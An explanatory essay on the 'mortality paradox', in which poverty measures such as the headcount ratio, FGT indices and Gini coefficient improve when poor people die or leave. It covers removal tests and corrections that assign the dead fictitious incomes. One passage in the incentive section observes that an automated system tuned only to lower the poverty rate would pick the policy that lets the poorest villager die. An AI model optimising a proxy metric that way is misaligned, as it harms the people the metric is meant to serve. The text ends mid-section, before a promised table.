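# Poverty and welfare measures that improve when the worst-off die or disappear

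## How a death can lower a poverty rate

The mortality paradox is a fault in poverty measurement in which measured poverty falls because poor people die. It occurs because a poverty rate covers only the people who are alive when the survey takes place.

In a village of ten people, three have incomes of 2, 6 and 8, and the other seven have 20 each. If anyone with less than 10 counts as poor, the poverty rate is 30%. When the villager with an income of 2 dies, two of the nine survivors are poor, so the rate falls to 22% even though no survivor's income has risen.

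People also leave a count like this one when they migrate, drop out of a programme or lose their place in it. Their departure affects any score that averages over the people who remain in the same way a death does.

### Counting the poor and weighing them

The village's poverty line is 10, so anyone with an income below 10 counts as poor. Real poverty lines rest on judgements about what people need to live on. The World Bank bases its current international lines of $3.00, $4.20 and $8.30 a day on 1,747 national poverty lines that it compiled from 163 countries. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, 811 million people lived on less than $3 a day in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990.

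The headcount ratio, H = q/n, is the share of living people below the poverty line, where q is the number of poor people and n is the total number of people. It is easy to explain but very crude. In *Poverty*, the economist Amartya Sen (1976) proposed a replacement derived from axioms, or conditions that an acceptable measure should meet. The paper, which also appeared in Spanish as *Un enfoque ordinal para medir la pobreza* (1998), first divides the measurement of poverty into two tasks: deciding who is poor, and summarizing the information about the poor in one number. Economists had worked hard on the first task but very little on the second.

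Sen's monotonicity axiom requires measured poverty to rise when a poor person's income falls. The transfer axiom requires it to rise when a poor person gives income to someone richer. The headcount ratio fails both. Suppose three people in a village of ten are poor. If the poorest villager's income falls from 2 to 1, the poverty rate stays at 30%. If that villager instead gives all 2 to a poor villager with an income of 8, who then reaches the poverty line, the rate falls to 20%.

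Sen's own measure gives each poor person's shortfall a weight that depends on rank, with the largest weight for the poorest. For large numbers of poor people it comes to

S = H[I + (1 − I)G]

where I is the average shortfall of the poor as a share of the poverty line, and G is the Gini coefficient of their incomes (a measure of inequality that starts at 0 when everyone has the same). For the village, H is 0.3, I is 0.47 and G is 0.25, which gives 0.18.

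The measures in general use today grew out of practical work on Kenya. Erik Thorbecke, an economist at Cornell University, had advised the Kenyan finance ministry on a development plan aimed largely at malnutrition. He had doubts about weighting people by rank, as Sen's measure does, and Sen's national figure could not be broken down into regional ones. With his student Joel Greer and the theorist James Foster, Thorbecke instead weighted each shortfall by its own size. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke (2010) recall in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* that the journal editor was "not anxious to publish 'another poverty index'". The paper came out anyway, as Foster, Greer and Thorbecke's *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (1984), and the World Bank and many UN agencies now report the measures regularly.

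The FGT measures, named after the three, have the formula

P_α = (1/n) × Σ [(z − y_i) / z]^α

where z is the poverty line, y_i is the income of person i, and the sum runs over the poor only. The bracket is a person's shortfall as a proportion of the line: 0.8 for the villager on 2, 0.4 for the one on 6 and 0.2 for the one on 8. The power α sets how heavily the large shortfalls count. At α = 0 every poor person counts as 1, and the formula gives the headcount ratio. At α = 1 it gives the average shortfall over the whole population, which economists call the poverty gap. At α = 2 a person with twice the shortfall counts four times as much.

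| Measure | All ten alive | Poorest gives 2 to the villager on 8 | Poorest dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio (α = 0) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Poverty gap (α = 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.067 |
| Squared gap (α = 2) | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.022 |

On the transfer, only the squared gap moves in the direction Sen wanted. On the death, all three fall.

### How economists noticed

When a poor person dies, poverty as measured by the headcount ratio falls. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2003) describes this as perhaps a more glaring paradox than the one Sen had found in the ratio. The newer measures that economists developed in response to Sen had the same fault.

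When the poorest person in the village dies, the measures that give more weight to the poorest fall further. The headcount ratio falls by about a quarter, the poverty gap by about half and the squared gap by almost three quarters. Sen's measure falls from 0.18 to 0.08. An FGT measure is the average of everyone's poverty scores, so removing someone whose score is far above the average lowers it. The squared gap's extra weight on the poorest is its main advantage when everyone stays alive, but it also raises the poorest villager's score further above the average, which makes the death look like a larger improvement.

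The abstract of the journal version of *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2007) adds the words "because of poverty" to its statement that the death of a poor person reduces poverty. A poor person's death lowers the rate whatever the cause, but the added words pick out the case that is hardest to accept, where poverty kills someone and the poverty figures improve as a result. Kanbur and Mukherjee's remedy was to keep the dead in the count until they would have reached a normative age of around 80.

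Kanbur and Mukherjee point to a similar problem in average utilitarianism, the view that a society is better the higher its average welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen had objected in 1989 that this view ends up recommending the death of everyone below the average. Kanbur and Mukherjee also mention health economics, where the early death of poor people in bad health raises the average health of the population. Something close to the paradox appears in the first footnote of Sen's article, which quotes Friedrich Engels on England's New Poor Law. Engels wrote that where there had been three or four million paupers, there now appeared to be one million, and the rest, still poor, had simply disappeared. These paupers had left the record but were still alive, and Sen used the quotation to make a different point, that the number of poor people can hold steady while they get poorer.

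In *On Mortality and Poverty*, Khan (2004) independently showed the same perverse result with the headcount ratio. Khan proposed an "axiom of biological stress" to cover premature deaths among the poor, and adjusted the headcount ratio to satisfy it.

Kanbur and Mukherjee were already writing of a "mortality paradox" in 2003. Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2012), in *Measuring Poverty Without The Mortality Paradox*, put the name in their title and stated the problem in terms of survival rates: the worse the survival conditions of the poor, the lower measured poverty. Their model follows one generation from youth to old age. In the simplest case nobody's income ever changes. If a share p of the young are poor, and the poor reach old age at a rate s_P and everyone else at a rate s_R, then the poverty rate among the old is

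p·s_P / [p·s_P + (1 − p)·s_R]

If the poor and the rest survive at equal rates, this equals p. If 30% of people are poor, as in the village, and half of the poor and nine tenths of the rest reach old age, the old-age poverty rate is about 19%. If none of the poor survive, the rate is zero, the same as if old-age poverty had been eliminated.

### Who dies early

Deaths lower the poverty rate overall only where poor people die at higher rates than other people, which they do nearly everywhere researchers have looked. In France in 2020–2024, men in the wealthiest 5% could expect to live 13 years longer than men in the poorest 5%, and the gap for women was 9 years, according to *The gap in life expectancy between low-income and high-income individuals widened* (Blanpain, 2025), a study for the national statistics office. At age 50, the poorest men were seven times as likely as the wealthiest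 to die within the year.

These gaps change over time and differ between countries. The French gap had widened since 2012–2016. Jönköping University's *Life expectancy differences increasing* (2025) reports that in Sweden, the life expectancy gap between men with the lowest and highest incomes grew from about 3.5 years in the 1960s to almost eleven in the 2010s, despite decades of income equalisation. Brown University's *Even the richest Americans face shorter lifespans than their European counterparts* (2025) describes a comparison of more than 73,000 adults aged 50 to 85, in which the survival gap between rich and poor was much larger in the United States than in Europe.

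Lefebvre and colleagues cite an exception, a 2006 study by Snyder and Evans that found higher mortality in the higher income groups. But poorer people usually die earlier, so an old-age poverty rate always describes a population that has already lost more of its poor. The size of this effect differs between countries and between decades. Equal rates for Sweden in 1965 and 2015 would not mean that people's experiences of poverty were equal.

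### A statistic, a judgement and an incentive

The 22% poverty rate after the death is accurate, because two of the nine living villagers are poor. Anyone budgeting for next year's food aid needs that figure. Whether it misleads depends on how people use it.

The fall from 30% to 22% is a biased measure of whether poor villagers are doing better. The bias is a selection problem, as in any survey that loses part of its sample, and an analyst can correct it by estimating what the rate would have been if the person who died had lived. This correction doesn't require a view on how bad it is to die.

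A government that ranks years or regions by their poverty rates, treating lower as better, makes a value judgement. In the village, that judgement is wrong, even if the government understands the statistic perfectly. *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025) grants that some destitute people might seem worse off than if they were dead, but holds that policy can hardly start from the assumption that a poor person's death is a social improvement. *Normative Indicators Combining Poverty and Mortality* (Decerf, 2022), a survey of the field, separates indicators that treat mortality as bad in itself from studies of how selective mortality changes poverty figures.

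The two corrections also differ in size. Using Belgian data, Lefebvre and colleagues found that adding the missing people back at their former incomes raised poverty rates by only about one percentage point, while counting premature death as a deprivation in its own right raised them by six or seven.

Someone who is judged on the poverty rate and has some influence over who is counted in it has an incentive to let poor people die. Suppose the village council is judged on this rate and can afford either medicine that would keep the poorest villager alive or an extra 2 units of income for the villager who has 8. If it buys the medicine, everyone lives and the rate stays at 30%. If it pays the supplement, the poorest villager dies, the villager with 8 reaches the poverty line, and the rate falls to one in nine, or 11%. A council that aimed only to lower the rate would choose the supplement even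 if no member wished anyone dead, and so would an automated system tuned to the same goal.

Correcting the statistic does not necessarily remove the incentive to let a poor person die. If the council's statistician keeps counting the dead villager as poor, the poverty rate is still 30% with the medicine and two in ten, or 20%, with the supplement. The death no longer biases the rate, but the council still gets a lower rate by choosing the supplement and letting the villager die.

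### Falling poverty in times of high mortality

*Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) reports that extreme poverty in Botswana fell from 33.6% to 29.5% between 1990 and 2000, while life expectancy dropped from 63.6 to 45.6 years. These figures alone cannot show that rising mortality lowered the poverty rate.

People above the poverty line die as well, and their deaths raise the poverty rate. If one of the villagers on 20 dies, the rate goes up to 33%. Deaths also affect the survivors. A household may lose its earner, or wages may shift because there are fewer workers and less saving. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* (Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2019) models such effects with overlapping generations of young and old. In that model, keeping the prematurely dead alive could raise or lower the poverty rate.

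Ravallion's *On the contribution of demographic change to aggregate poverty measures* estimates that the higher death rates of poor people accounted for 10 to 30% of the developing world's trend reduction in "$1 a day" poverty in the 1990s. But poor people also had more children, and on plausible estimates this raised measured poverty by more than the deaths lowered it.

In *Missing Poor in the U.S.* (2019), Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere made the most direct attempt to isolate the effect of deaths, by comparing American states. For each state, they divided the life expectancy of the richest quarter by that of the poorest quarter and compared this ratio with the poverty rate among people aged 65 and over. A correlation between the two would prove little, because widespread poverty may itself overstretch the programmes that keep poor people alive, and a third factor such as unemployment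 may reduce deaths from accidents at work while raising poverty. So they used air pollution as an instrument, a variable that should shift the mortality gap without affecting old-age poverty by any other route.

They found that a 1% rise in the ratio lowered the old-age poverty rate by 9% (not nine percentage points). The ratio varies little between states, from roughly 1.06 to 1.17 in 2014, so a 1% rise is sizeable. The instrument is the weak point, because pollution can also leave survivors too ill to work, and heavily polluted states may differ in their industries and pensions. The result therefore depends on how well the control variables account for such differences. Taken at face value, the correction adds between one and three percentage points to old-age poverty rates. It also changes how some states rank. For example, Massachusetts has more old-age poverty than Maryland on the standard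 figures, but less after the correction.

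## Testing a measure by taking one person out

The removal test shows whether deaths can distort a poverty or welfare measure. The test is to compute a score, remove one person, leave everyone else's income unchanged and compute the score again. If the score improves, the measure counts that person's absence as progress. This takes only arithmetic, whereas estimating how far deaths have distorted a published poverty rate takes survival data and some strong assumptions.

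The test leaves out the effects of a death on the survivors' incomes, which vary from case to case.

### Averages

Most poverty and welfare measures are averages of individual scores. Write w_i for the score of person i and W for the average over n people, so that the scores add up to nW. Without person i, the other n − 1 people have a total of nW − w_i, and the average changes by

(nW − w_i)/(n − 1) − W = (W − w_i)/(n − 1)

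Removing person i from a group of n changes the average W by (W − w_i)/(n − 1), so the average rises exactly when w_i is below W. Mean income in the village of ten is 15.6. If the villager with an income of 2 leaves, the mean rises by 13.6/9, or about 1.5, to 17.1. This can happen even when nobody is poor. Among ten millionaires, the death of the least wealthy would raise the group's mean wealth.

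FGT measures are also averages, but higher values mean more poverty. Let g_i be person i's poverty score (the proportional shortfall raised to the power α, or zero for anyone who isn't poor) and P the average of these scores. Removing person i changes P by (P − g_i)/(n − 1), so it lowers measured poverty exactly when g_i is greater than P.

The table applies the test to the village and includes some measures that aren't simple averages. Lower is better in the first six rows, and higher is better in the last three.

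| Measure | All ten | Without the villager on 2 | Without the villager on 8 | Without one villager on 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount ratio | 30% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Poverty gap | 0.140 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.156 |
| Squared gap (α = 2) | 0.084 | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.093 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Average shortfall among the poor | 0.467 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.467 |
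| Gini coefficient | 0.205 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.225 |
| Mean income | 15.6 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 15.1 |
| Minimum income | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total income | 156 | 154 | 148 | 136 |

When the poorest villager leaves, every row improves except total income.

### Which deaths lower measured poverty

Kanbur and Mukherjee claim that a poor person's death lowers measured poverty. This is true of the headcount ratio unless everyone is poor, because each poor person scores 1 and the average is below 1. For the other FGT measures, it depends on who dies. The villager on 8 has a squared shortfall of 0.04, which is below the village average of 0.084, so this villager's death raises the squared gap to 0.089.

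Lefebvre, Pestieau and Ponthière (2013), in *FGT Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox*, proved a general version of this for a model in which people pass from youth to old age and their incomes may change between the two. When one income group's chances of survival get worse, measured old-age poverty falls if the members who died would have been poorer, on the FGT score, than the average survivor, and rises if they would have been less poor. The article appeared in revised form as Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere's *FGT Old-Age Poverty Measures and the Mortality Paradox* (2018). Its 2016 preprint adds a condition under which no change in survival can affect the measure: every income group must face the same expected poverty in old age. Real societies are unlikely to meet this condition, since people who are poor when young are more likely to be poor when old.

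Solving g_i > P for income gives a cut-off. Removing a poor person with income y lowers the measure when

y < z(1 − P_α^(1/α))

where z is the poverty line. In the village the cut-off is 8.6 for the poverty gap and 7.1 for the squared gap. At α = 4 it is 5.4, and only the death of the poorest villager still lowers measured poverty. Putting more weight on deep poverty therefore leaves fewer people whose deaths improve the score, but the remaining improvements are larger in proportion: at α = 4 the poorest villager's death takes away 93% of measured poverty, against 74% at α = 2.

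The cut-off also depends on how poor everyone else is. When the poverty gap is 0.5, a death lowers the gap only if the person lived on less than half the poverty line.

Deaths can raise or lower a distribution-sensitive poverty measure, but Lefebvre and colleagues found that across 11 European countries, deaths generally made FGT measures understate old-age poverty. The bias was larger for the distribution-sensitive measures than for the headcount ratio.

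### Totals and minimums

Removing a person changes a total by that person's score. If a higher total is better, removing someone improves it only when their score is negative. The village's total income falls from 156 to 154 when the poorest villager dies, so total income passes the test.

But the total passes the test less reliably than it seems to. If the villager's 2 is rent from a field and a neighbour inherits the field, the total stays at 156 after the death. If the village accounts deduct 5 in food aid to the same villager, that villager's net score is −3 and the death raises the total from 151 to 154. Any total that subtracts the cost of supporting people can include negative scores, usually for those who need the most support.

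A total of poverty scores behaves differently, because every poor person adds to it. Hassoun (2010), in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?*, recommends such totals because they satisfy the "no mere addition" axiom, under which adding someone who isn't poor should not reduce poverty. If ten newcomers with incomes of 20 move into the village, the headcount ratio falls from 30% to 15%, although nothing has changed for the three poor villagers. Sen's measure and the FGT measures violate the axiom because they divide by the size of the population. Hassoun drops the division, so the sum of squared shortfalls stays at 0.84 when the newcomers arrive.

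But without the division there is no average for a poor person to fall below, so every poor person's death counts as an improvement. The death of the villager on 8 raises the squared gap but lowers the sum. Hassoun concedes in a footnote that the undivided index would make killing poor people look like a way to meet need, but replies that reducing poverty is no reason to kill anyone and that using any metric for policy takes judgement. That is a fair defence of the index as a description, but it doesn't help when an official or a program is told only to bring the number down.

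*Population Growth and Poverty Measurement* (Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2002) proposes a compromise: add up the poverty scores and subtract a term that grows with the population n, such as c·log(1 + n), where the constant c sets the weight on population size. Removing someone then lowers the index if their score exceeds c·log((n + 1)/n). With c = 1 and squared shortfalls, this threshold is about 0.095 in the village, so the deaths of the villagers on 2 and 6 still count as improvements.

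If one person has a lower income than everyone else, removing that person always raises the minimum, here from 2 to 6, and removing anyone else leaves it unchanged. If two people share the lowest income, the minimum rises only when both die. FGT measures behave more like the minimum as α grows. Subramanian (2012), in *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality*, notes that with a very large α they rank societies by the position of the poorest person alone.

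The ethical case for each of these rules is separate from whether it passes this test. A rule may be attractive for a fixed group of people and still fail when one person is taken out.

### Ratios and inequality

Everyone adds 1 to the denominator of an average, but in other ratios people add different amounts, or nothing. If person i adds a_i to the numerator and b_i to the denominator of a ratio A/B, removing that person lowers the ratio when a_i/b_i is greater than A/B.

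The average shortfall among the poor, which economists call the income-gap ratio, has only poor people in its denominator. It rises from 0.467 to 0.600 when the villager on 8 dies, and it rises just as much if a pay rise to 10 lifts that villager out of poverty. A measure can therefore get worse when someone leaves its denominator because their life has improved.

Populations also grow, so the number of poor people can rise while their share of the population falls. Chakravarty and colleagues cite World Bank figures for people living on less than two dollars a day between 1987 and 1998. Their number rose from 2.5 to 2.8 billion, while their share of the world's population fell from 61.0% to 56.1%. In Ghana between 1987 and 1991, the poverty rate fell by about a percentage point a year, but the number of poor people increased. The World Bank and the IMF cited the rate as evidence that their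 policies worked, while critics pointed to the people they saw in the streets. Subramanian (2002), in *Counting the poor*, traces such disputes to a failure to say whether "the extent of poverty" means an amount or an amount per head. The mortality paradox affects both measures, since the poorest villager's death lowers both the number of poor people and their share.

The Gini coefficient compares people in pairs, so no one has an individual score to set against the average. It equals the sum of the income differences over all pairs, divided by the number of people times total income. For the village that is 320/(10 × 156), or 0.205. The poorest villager accounts for 136 of the 320, and removing this villager lowers the coefficient to 184/(9 × 154), or 0.133.

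In general, a removal lowers the Gini coefficient G when

D_i > G[T + (n − 1)x_i]

where x_i is the person's income, D_i is the sum of that person's income differences from everyone else, and T is total income before the removal. People far from the others in either direction tend to meet this condition, so the death of an isolated rich person can lower measured inequality just as the poorest villager's death does. Where poverty is the norm, a poor person's death can raise it. In a village with nine people on 2 and one on 20, the coefficient goes from 0.426 to 0.444 when one of the nine dies.

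### Giving the dead a score

A village of ten that has lost its poorest member has the same incomes as a village that only ever had the other nine, so any measure that uses only the incomes of living people gives both the same score. Changing the formula can't make such a measure reflect the loss.

Some sensible requirements make the paradox unavoidable. Subramanian describes a weak "poverty growth" axiom: if all the poor have the same income and at least one person isn't poor, adding another equally poor person should raise measured poverty. Most people would accept that for a birth or an arrival, but the axiom also implies that measured poverty should fall when one of those poor people dies.

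A repair therefore needs a record of who has died. The simplest one keeps n fixed and gives the dead person a score, w_D. The average then changes by

(w_D − w_i)/n

so the death improves the average only if w_D is higher than the score the person would have had alive. The population average has dropped out of the condition. For a poverty measure the inequality turns round, and a death lowers measured poverty only if the dead person's poverty score, g_D, is less than g_i. Lefebvre and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their model: the adjusted measure ignores a change in one group's mortality if and only if the group's survivors and its dead have the same average poverty score.

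If the poorest villager dies, the squared gap depends on g_D as follows:

| Score given to the dead villager | Squared gap after the death (0.084 before) |
|---|---|
| 0.04, as for an income of 8 | 0.024 |
| 0.64, the villager's own score | 0.084 |
| 1, as for an income of 0 | 0.120 |

Giving every dead person the same score, g_D, prevents a death from improving the measure only if g_D is at least as high as the worst score among the living. A measure can instead tie each dead person's score to that person's circumstances. Economists have proposed several versions of both approaches. In the headcount ratio, a poor person already has the maximum score of 1, so a poor person's death cannot raise the rate unless the measure scores death above poverty.

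The same condition applies to people who leave in other ways. For migrants, Kanbur and Mukherjee tentatively suggest assigning them an income equal to the poverty line for the years they spend elsewhere, so that their actual income in those years doesn't affect the measure. But an income at the line has a poverty score of zero. If the village expels its poorest member and applies this rule, the squared gap falls from 0.084 to 0.020, slightly further than if the village had stopped counting that person.

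When incomes change over time, w_D should be compared with the score the person would have had later. Suppose a villager on 20 is about to lose a job and drop to 8, which would raise the squared gap from 0.084 to 0.088. If the villager dies first and the statistician carries the old income forward, the squared gap stays at 0.084, so the death makes next year's figure better than it would have been. Lefèbvre and colleagues show that, when old incomes are carried forward, the headcount ratio falls with higher mortality among people who don't start out poor and rises with higher mortality among people who do, because some of the latter would have escaped poverty.

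In the village council's choice between medicine and an income supplement, the squared gap is 0.084 with the medicine and (0.16 + g_D)/10 with the supplement, where g_D is the dead person's score. The council therefore buys the medicine only if g_D is above 0.68, which is more than the poorest villager's living score of 0.64. A neutral score is thus too low to remove the incentive to let someone die when choosing between policies. The dead person's score has to exceed the living one by more than the total improvement that the same money could bring to everyone else.

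### Running the test

1. List every way out of the count. Besides death, these include migration, exclusion, dropping out and never being born, and for some ratios also rising above the line. For each one, write down whether the person stays in the denominator and with what score. List the ways in as well, since well-off newcomers can dilute a poverty rate.

2. Remove one person at each level, from the worst-off to the best-off, and record the direction of the change. Include someone just under the poverty line. A tester who tried only the poorest villager would conclude that every poor person's death lowers the squared gap.

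3. Remove groups. The death of the villager on 8 raises the squared gap when everyone else is alive, but once the poorest villager has died it lowers it, from 0.022 to 0.020, because the average has fallen below that villager's score. For an average, the most damaging group of a given size is simply the people with the worst scores. For the Gini coefficient, *Differentially Private Computation of the Gini Index for Income Inequality* offers a shortcut in one direction: this 2025 paper proves that removing a run of neighbouring incomes is enough to reach the highest possible coefficient. To find how far the loss of three villagers could raise inequality, a tester needs to try 8 runs instead of 120 groups.

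Another test is to remove an equal share of every income group. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists as a standard axiom that an inequality measure should not change when everyone in a population is duplicated at the same income. FGT measures have the same property. If two identical villages merge and a flood then kills one person from each matching pair, the Gini coefficient and every FGT measure stay the same, even though half the people have died.

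4. Repeat the removals over several periods, with incomes that change, and compare each result with what would have happened if the person had lived. Test lifetime measures in the same way. Kanbur and Mukherjee compare two populations that differ only in that the poorest person lives for two periods in one and for one period in the other. In the second period an ordinary poverty measure shows less poverty where that person has died. Averaging each person's poverty over the years he or she actually lived doesn't solve the problem, because one period on an income of 2 has the same average as two.

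## Keeping the dead in the count by giving them an income

Kanbur and Mukherjee propose keeping the dead in a poverty measure. To do this, a statistician has to choose an age that everyone ought to reach, then assign anyone who died younger an income for each year between their death and that age. Economists call this a fictitious income.

### Which of the dead to count

A measure that kept all the dead would include people who died of poverty in the Middle Ages, and Kanbur and Mukherjee doubt that those deaths should affect poverty figures today. They therefore set a normative lifespan, L, near the top of the range in rich countries, and suggest about 80 years. The measure then covers everyone born in the last L years, living or dead, and these people are its reference population. If L is 80, someone who dies at 30 stays in the reference population for another 50 years.

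To turn this into a formula, Kanbur and Mukherjee assume that incomes never change. Each person with income y_i lives for l_i years, and then exactly one new person with the same income takes their place. If l_i is 40, each living person has one predecessor who died at 40 but would otherwise still be in the count. The FGT measure becomes

P = (1/N) × Σ ⌈L/l_i⌉ × [(z − y_i)/z]^α

where ⌈L/l_i⌉ is L/l_i rounded up to a whole number and N is the sum of these weights over everyone. As before, the sum in P runs over the poor only.

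Suppose the three poor people in the village of ten live for 40 years and the other seven for 80. Each poor villager then counts twice and each other villager once, so N is 13 and the poverty rate is 6/13, or 46%, instead of 30%. The poverty gap rises from 0.14 to 0.22. If everyone lives equally long, the weights cancel and the formula gives the ordinary FGT measure.

The rounding is crude. With L at 80, lives of 40 and 79 years both get a weight of 2, but a life of 39 years gets a weight of 3. If the poor villagers' lives shortened from 40 years to 39, the poverty rate would jump from 46% to 56%. Using L/l_i without rounding avoids these jumps and gives the right average when birth dates are spread evenly over time.

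The assumption that every death brings a replacement causes a more serious problem. When lives at one income level get shorter, more people at that level enter the reference population, which can lower measured poverty. Suppose everyone in the village lives for 80 years except the villager on 8, who lives for 40. This villager counts twice, and because their squared shortfall of 0.04 is below the village average, the squared gap falls from 0.084 to 0.080. Early deaths among the rich also lower measured poverty. If one of the villagers on 20 also lived for only 40 years, the poverty rate would fall from 46% to 43%.

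Holding the number of births fixed removes this problem, because a death then doesn't change who is in the reference population. Kanbur and Mukherjee's lifetime version of the measure works this way. It assigns an income to each of n people in each of L periods, with fictitious incomes after death, and averages the poverty scores over all nL entries.

They illustrate it with two populations, a poverty line of $1 and an L of 100. In the first population, 20% of people are poor and live for 50 years. In the second, 15% are poor and live for 30. The poor in both populations have exactly $1 while alive and a fictitious income of 0 after death. Measured poverty is therefore 20% × 50/100 = 10% in the first population and 15% × 70/100 = 10.5% in the second, where fewer people are poor but they die sooner. Early death accounts for all of this measured poverty, since incomes in life are exactly at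 the line and an ordinary poverty gap would be zero in both populations.

Kanbur and Mukherjee warn that lowering L from 80 to 70 can change which population ranks as poorer. Suppose 20% of one population is poor and dies at 60, while 15% of another is poor and dies at 55. With L at 80, the same calculation gives 5% for the first population and 4.7% for the second. With L at 70, it gives 2.9% and 3.2%, so the second now ranks as poorer. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how long a life should be, which cannot be determined from survey data.

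### What income to give them

Kanbur and Mukherjee don't pick one fictitious income. They set conditions that any rule for choosing it should meet:

- It must rise with each of the incomes that the person had while alive.
- It must be positive and, for someone whose income never changed, no higher than that income.
- For someone who was never poor, it must be at least the poverty line, so that the early deaths of rich people don't add to poverty.
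- If all the person's past incomes double, it must double too. This keeps the result independent of the currency.

The second condition reflects a judgement that people are better off alive. Kanbur and Mukherjee mention the opposite view, that death may end a poor person's misery, but set it aside because it would bring back the paradoxes of population ethics they were trying to avoid.

These conditions allow the fictitious income to equal the dead person's past income, which makes the death neutral, or to be lower, which adds a penalty. If the villager with an income of 2 dies, a fictitious income of 2 keeps the village's poverty gap at 0.14, while a fictitious income of 0, the limiting case, raises it to 0.16. The headcount ratio stays at 30% either way.

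### Years spent elsewhere

Records also lack the later years of people who emigrate and the earlier years of people who immigrate. Filling those years with an income at the poverty line, as Kanbur and Mukherjee suggest, can hide a lot of poverty in a lifetime measure. If the villager on 2 emigrates at 40 and L is 80, their average lifetime shortfall drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and the village's lifetime poverty gap falls from 0.14 to 0.10, even if they are just as poor abroad. Carrying forward the last income before departure would make emigration neutral, but it would be wrong for people who left because they could earn more.

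Surveys can avoid some of this guesswork by following people who move. The Indonesian Family Life Survey did this, and four years after the first round its interviewers reached at least one member of 94% of the original households. Cogneau and Grimm (2004) use this survey to study deaths in *The Measurement of Income Distribution Dynamics when Demographics are correlated with Income*. They also point out that migration from the countryside to cities can lower rural poverty and raise urban poverty without changing anything for the people who stayed behind. A national rate avoids this problem, but a government that compares regions has to decide whether its figures describe the people who live in a region or the people who come from it.

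### When the correction is neutral

Lefebvre and colleagues define neutrality for old-age poverty more precisely with two conditions. Robustness to Mortality Changes requires measured poverty to stay the same when any group's chances of survival worsen. No Mobility Same Poverty requires that if nobody's income changes between youth and old age, the old-age poverty rate equals the rate among the young. Any measure that meets the robustness condition also meets the no-mobility condition, but the reverse holds only when incomes don't change.

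They then work out which fictitious incomes meet the no-mobility condition for the headcount ratio. Take 100 young people whose incomes never change, with the survival rates used earlier: half for the 30 who are poor and nine tenths for the rest. The uncorrected old-age rate is 19%, and the adjusted rates are as follows:

| Who gets a fictitious income | Where it lies | Adjusted old-age poverty rate |
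|---|---|---|
| Only the dead who were poor | Below the poverty line | 30% |
| Only the dead who were poor | At or above the line | 15% |
| All the dead | Below the line for those who were poor, at or above it for the rest | 30% |
| All the dead | Below the line | 37% |
| All the dead | At or above the line | 15% |

Kanbur and Mukherjee's conditions give 30%, the neutral answer. A fictitious income at or above the poverty line gives 15%, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected 19%. All of these rates divide by the original 100 people, including the seven who died without having been poor. If the statistician left those seven out, the first row would show 32%.

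Income mobility breaks this neutrality. Suppose that a third of the surviving poor escape poverty by old age and a tenth of the other survivors fall into it. If everyone lived, 27 of the 100 people would be poor. With the same deaths as before, 16.3 of the survivors are poor on average, and carrying forward the incomes of the dead adds another 15. The adjusted rate of 31.3% is higher than 27% because it still counts as poor five dead people who would have escaped poverty, while it omits fewer than one who would have become poor.

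In their study of 11 European countries, Lefèbvre and colleagues require, for neutrality, that each group's dead have the same average poverty score as its survivors. To meet this requirement, the statistician would have to assign incomes above the poverty line to a third of the dead poor and incomes below it to a tenth of the other dead, which gives a poverty rate of 27%. These fictitious incomes have to change whenever mobility changes.

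But survivors may be a poor guide to what the dead would have earned. *Aging and Death under a Dollar a Day* reports that in Indonesia and Vietnam, poor older adults were significantly more likely than others to die within five years. The data do not show whether poverty had made them ill or illness had made them poor. If illness was already lowering their incomes, they would probably have ended up poorer than survivors who started with the same income, so fictitious incomes copied from survivors would be too high.

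Cogneau and Grimm raise a deeper objection. If an income is too low for anyone to survive on, it makes no sense to imagine a dead person still living on it. They would therefore correct only for deaths that the final income distribution didn't cause, such as those from an earthquake or an epidemic that arrives from abroad. This makes the hypothetical world coherent, but it leaves out the people whom poverty killed. (Other economists regard the incomes that the dead would have had as irrelevant to how bad their deaths were.)

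Their objection is weaker against a fictitious income that only expresses how bad death is, since that income need not be enough to live on. But then the statistician needs a reason for choosing one figure over another.

### An income no better than death

Lefebvre and colleagues object that Kanbur and Mukherjee's conditions allow too many fictitious incomes to be of much use in practice, and that choosing among them implicitly sets an exchange rate between income and length of life. They would base that rate on people's own preferences. As the fictitious income, they propose the welfare-neutral income, at which a person would be indifferent between living another period and being dead.

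They argue that measured poverty should be consistent with welfare. Suppose the fictitious income is 5, and people would rather live on 5 than die. If an epidemic kills people who would otherwise have lived on 5, they are worse off, but measured poverty stays the same. A welfare-neutral fictitious income removes this mismatch, because measured poverty then stays constant only when death replaces a life that the person values no more than death.

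To calculate this income, Lefebvre and colleagues assume that lifetime welfare is the sum of the welfare in each period, with later periods discounted, and that being dead has a value of zero. The welfare-neutral income y_N is then the solution to

u(y_N) = 0

where u is the welfare from one period's income. Everyone with the same u has the same y_N, whatever they earned before. On other views of lifetime welfare this isn't true. For instance, if a life is only as good as its worst period, y_N depends on past income.

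The Belgian study uses u(y) = 5y^0.2 − 15.5, which gives a welfare-neutral income (y_N) of 284 euros a year, against a poverty line of 10,236 euros. In the later European study, the constant in this function is calculated from each country's average income and an estimate of how much extra pay people demand for dangerous work. With that study's values, y_N is always about 1.3% of average income. The difference between Norway (626 euros) and Estonia (54.5 euros) therefore reflects national income and isn't evidence that Norwegians need more for life to be worth living. The figures are also very uncertain, because the method extrapolates from trade-offs people make at ordinary wages to incomes of less than two euros a day.

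The exact income assigned to the dead doesn't affect the headcount ratio, as long as it is below the poverty line. Every premature death then counts as a case of poverty, even a rich person's. The table compares this with other ways of treating the dead in the village. It uses a welfare-neutral income of 0.3, about the same share of the poverty line as in Belgium.

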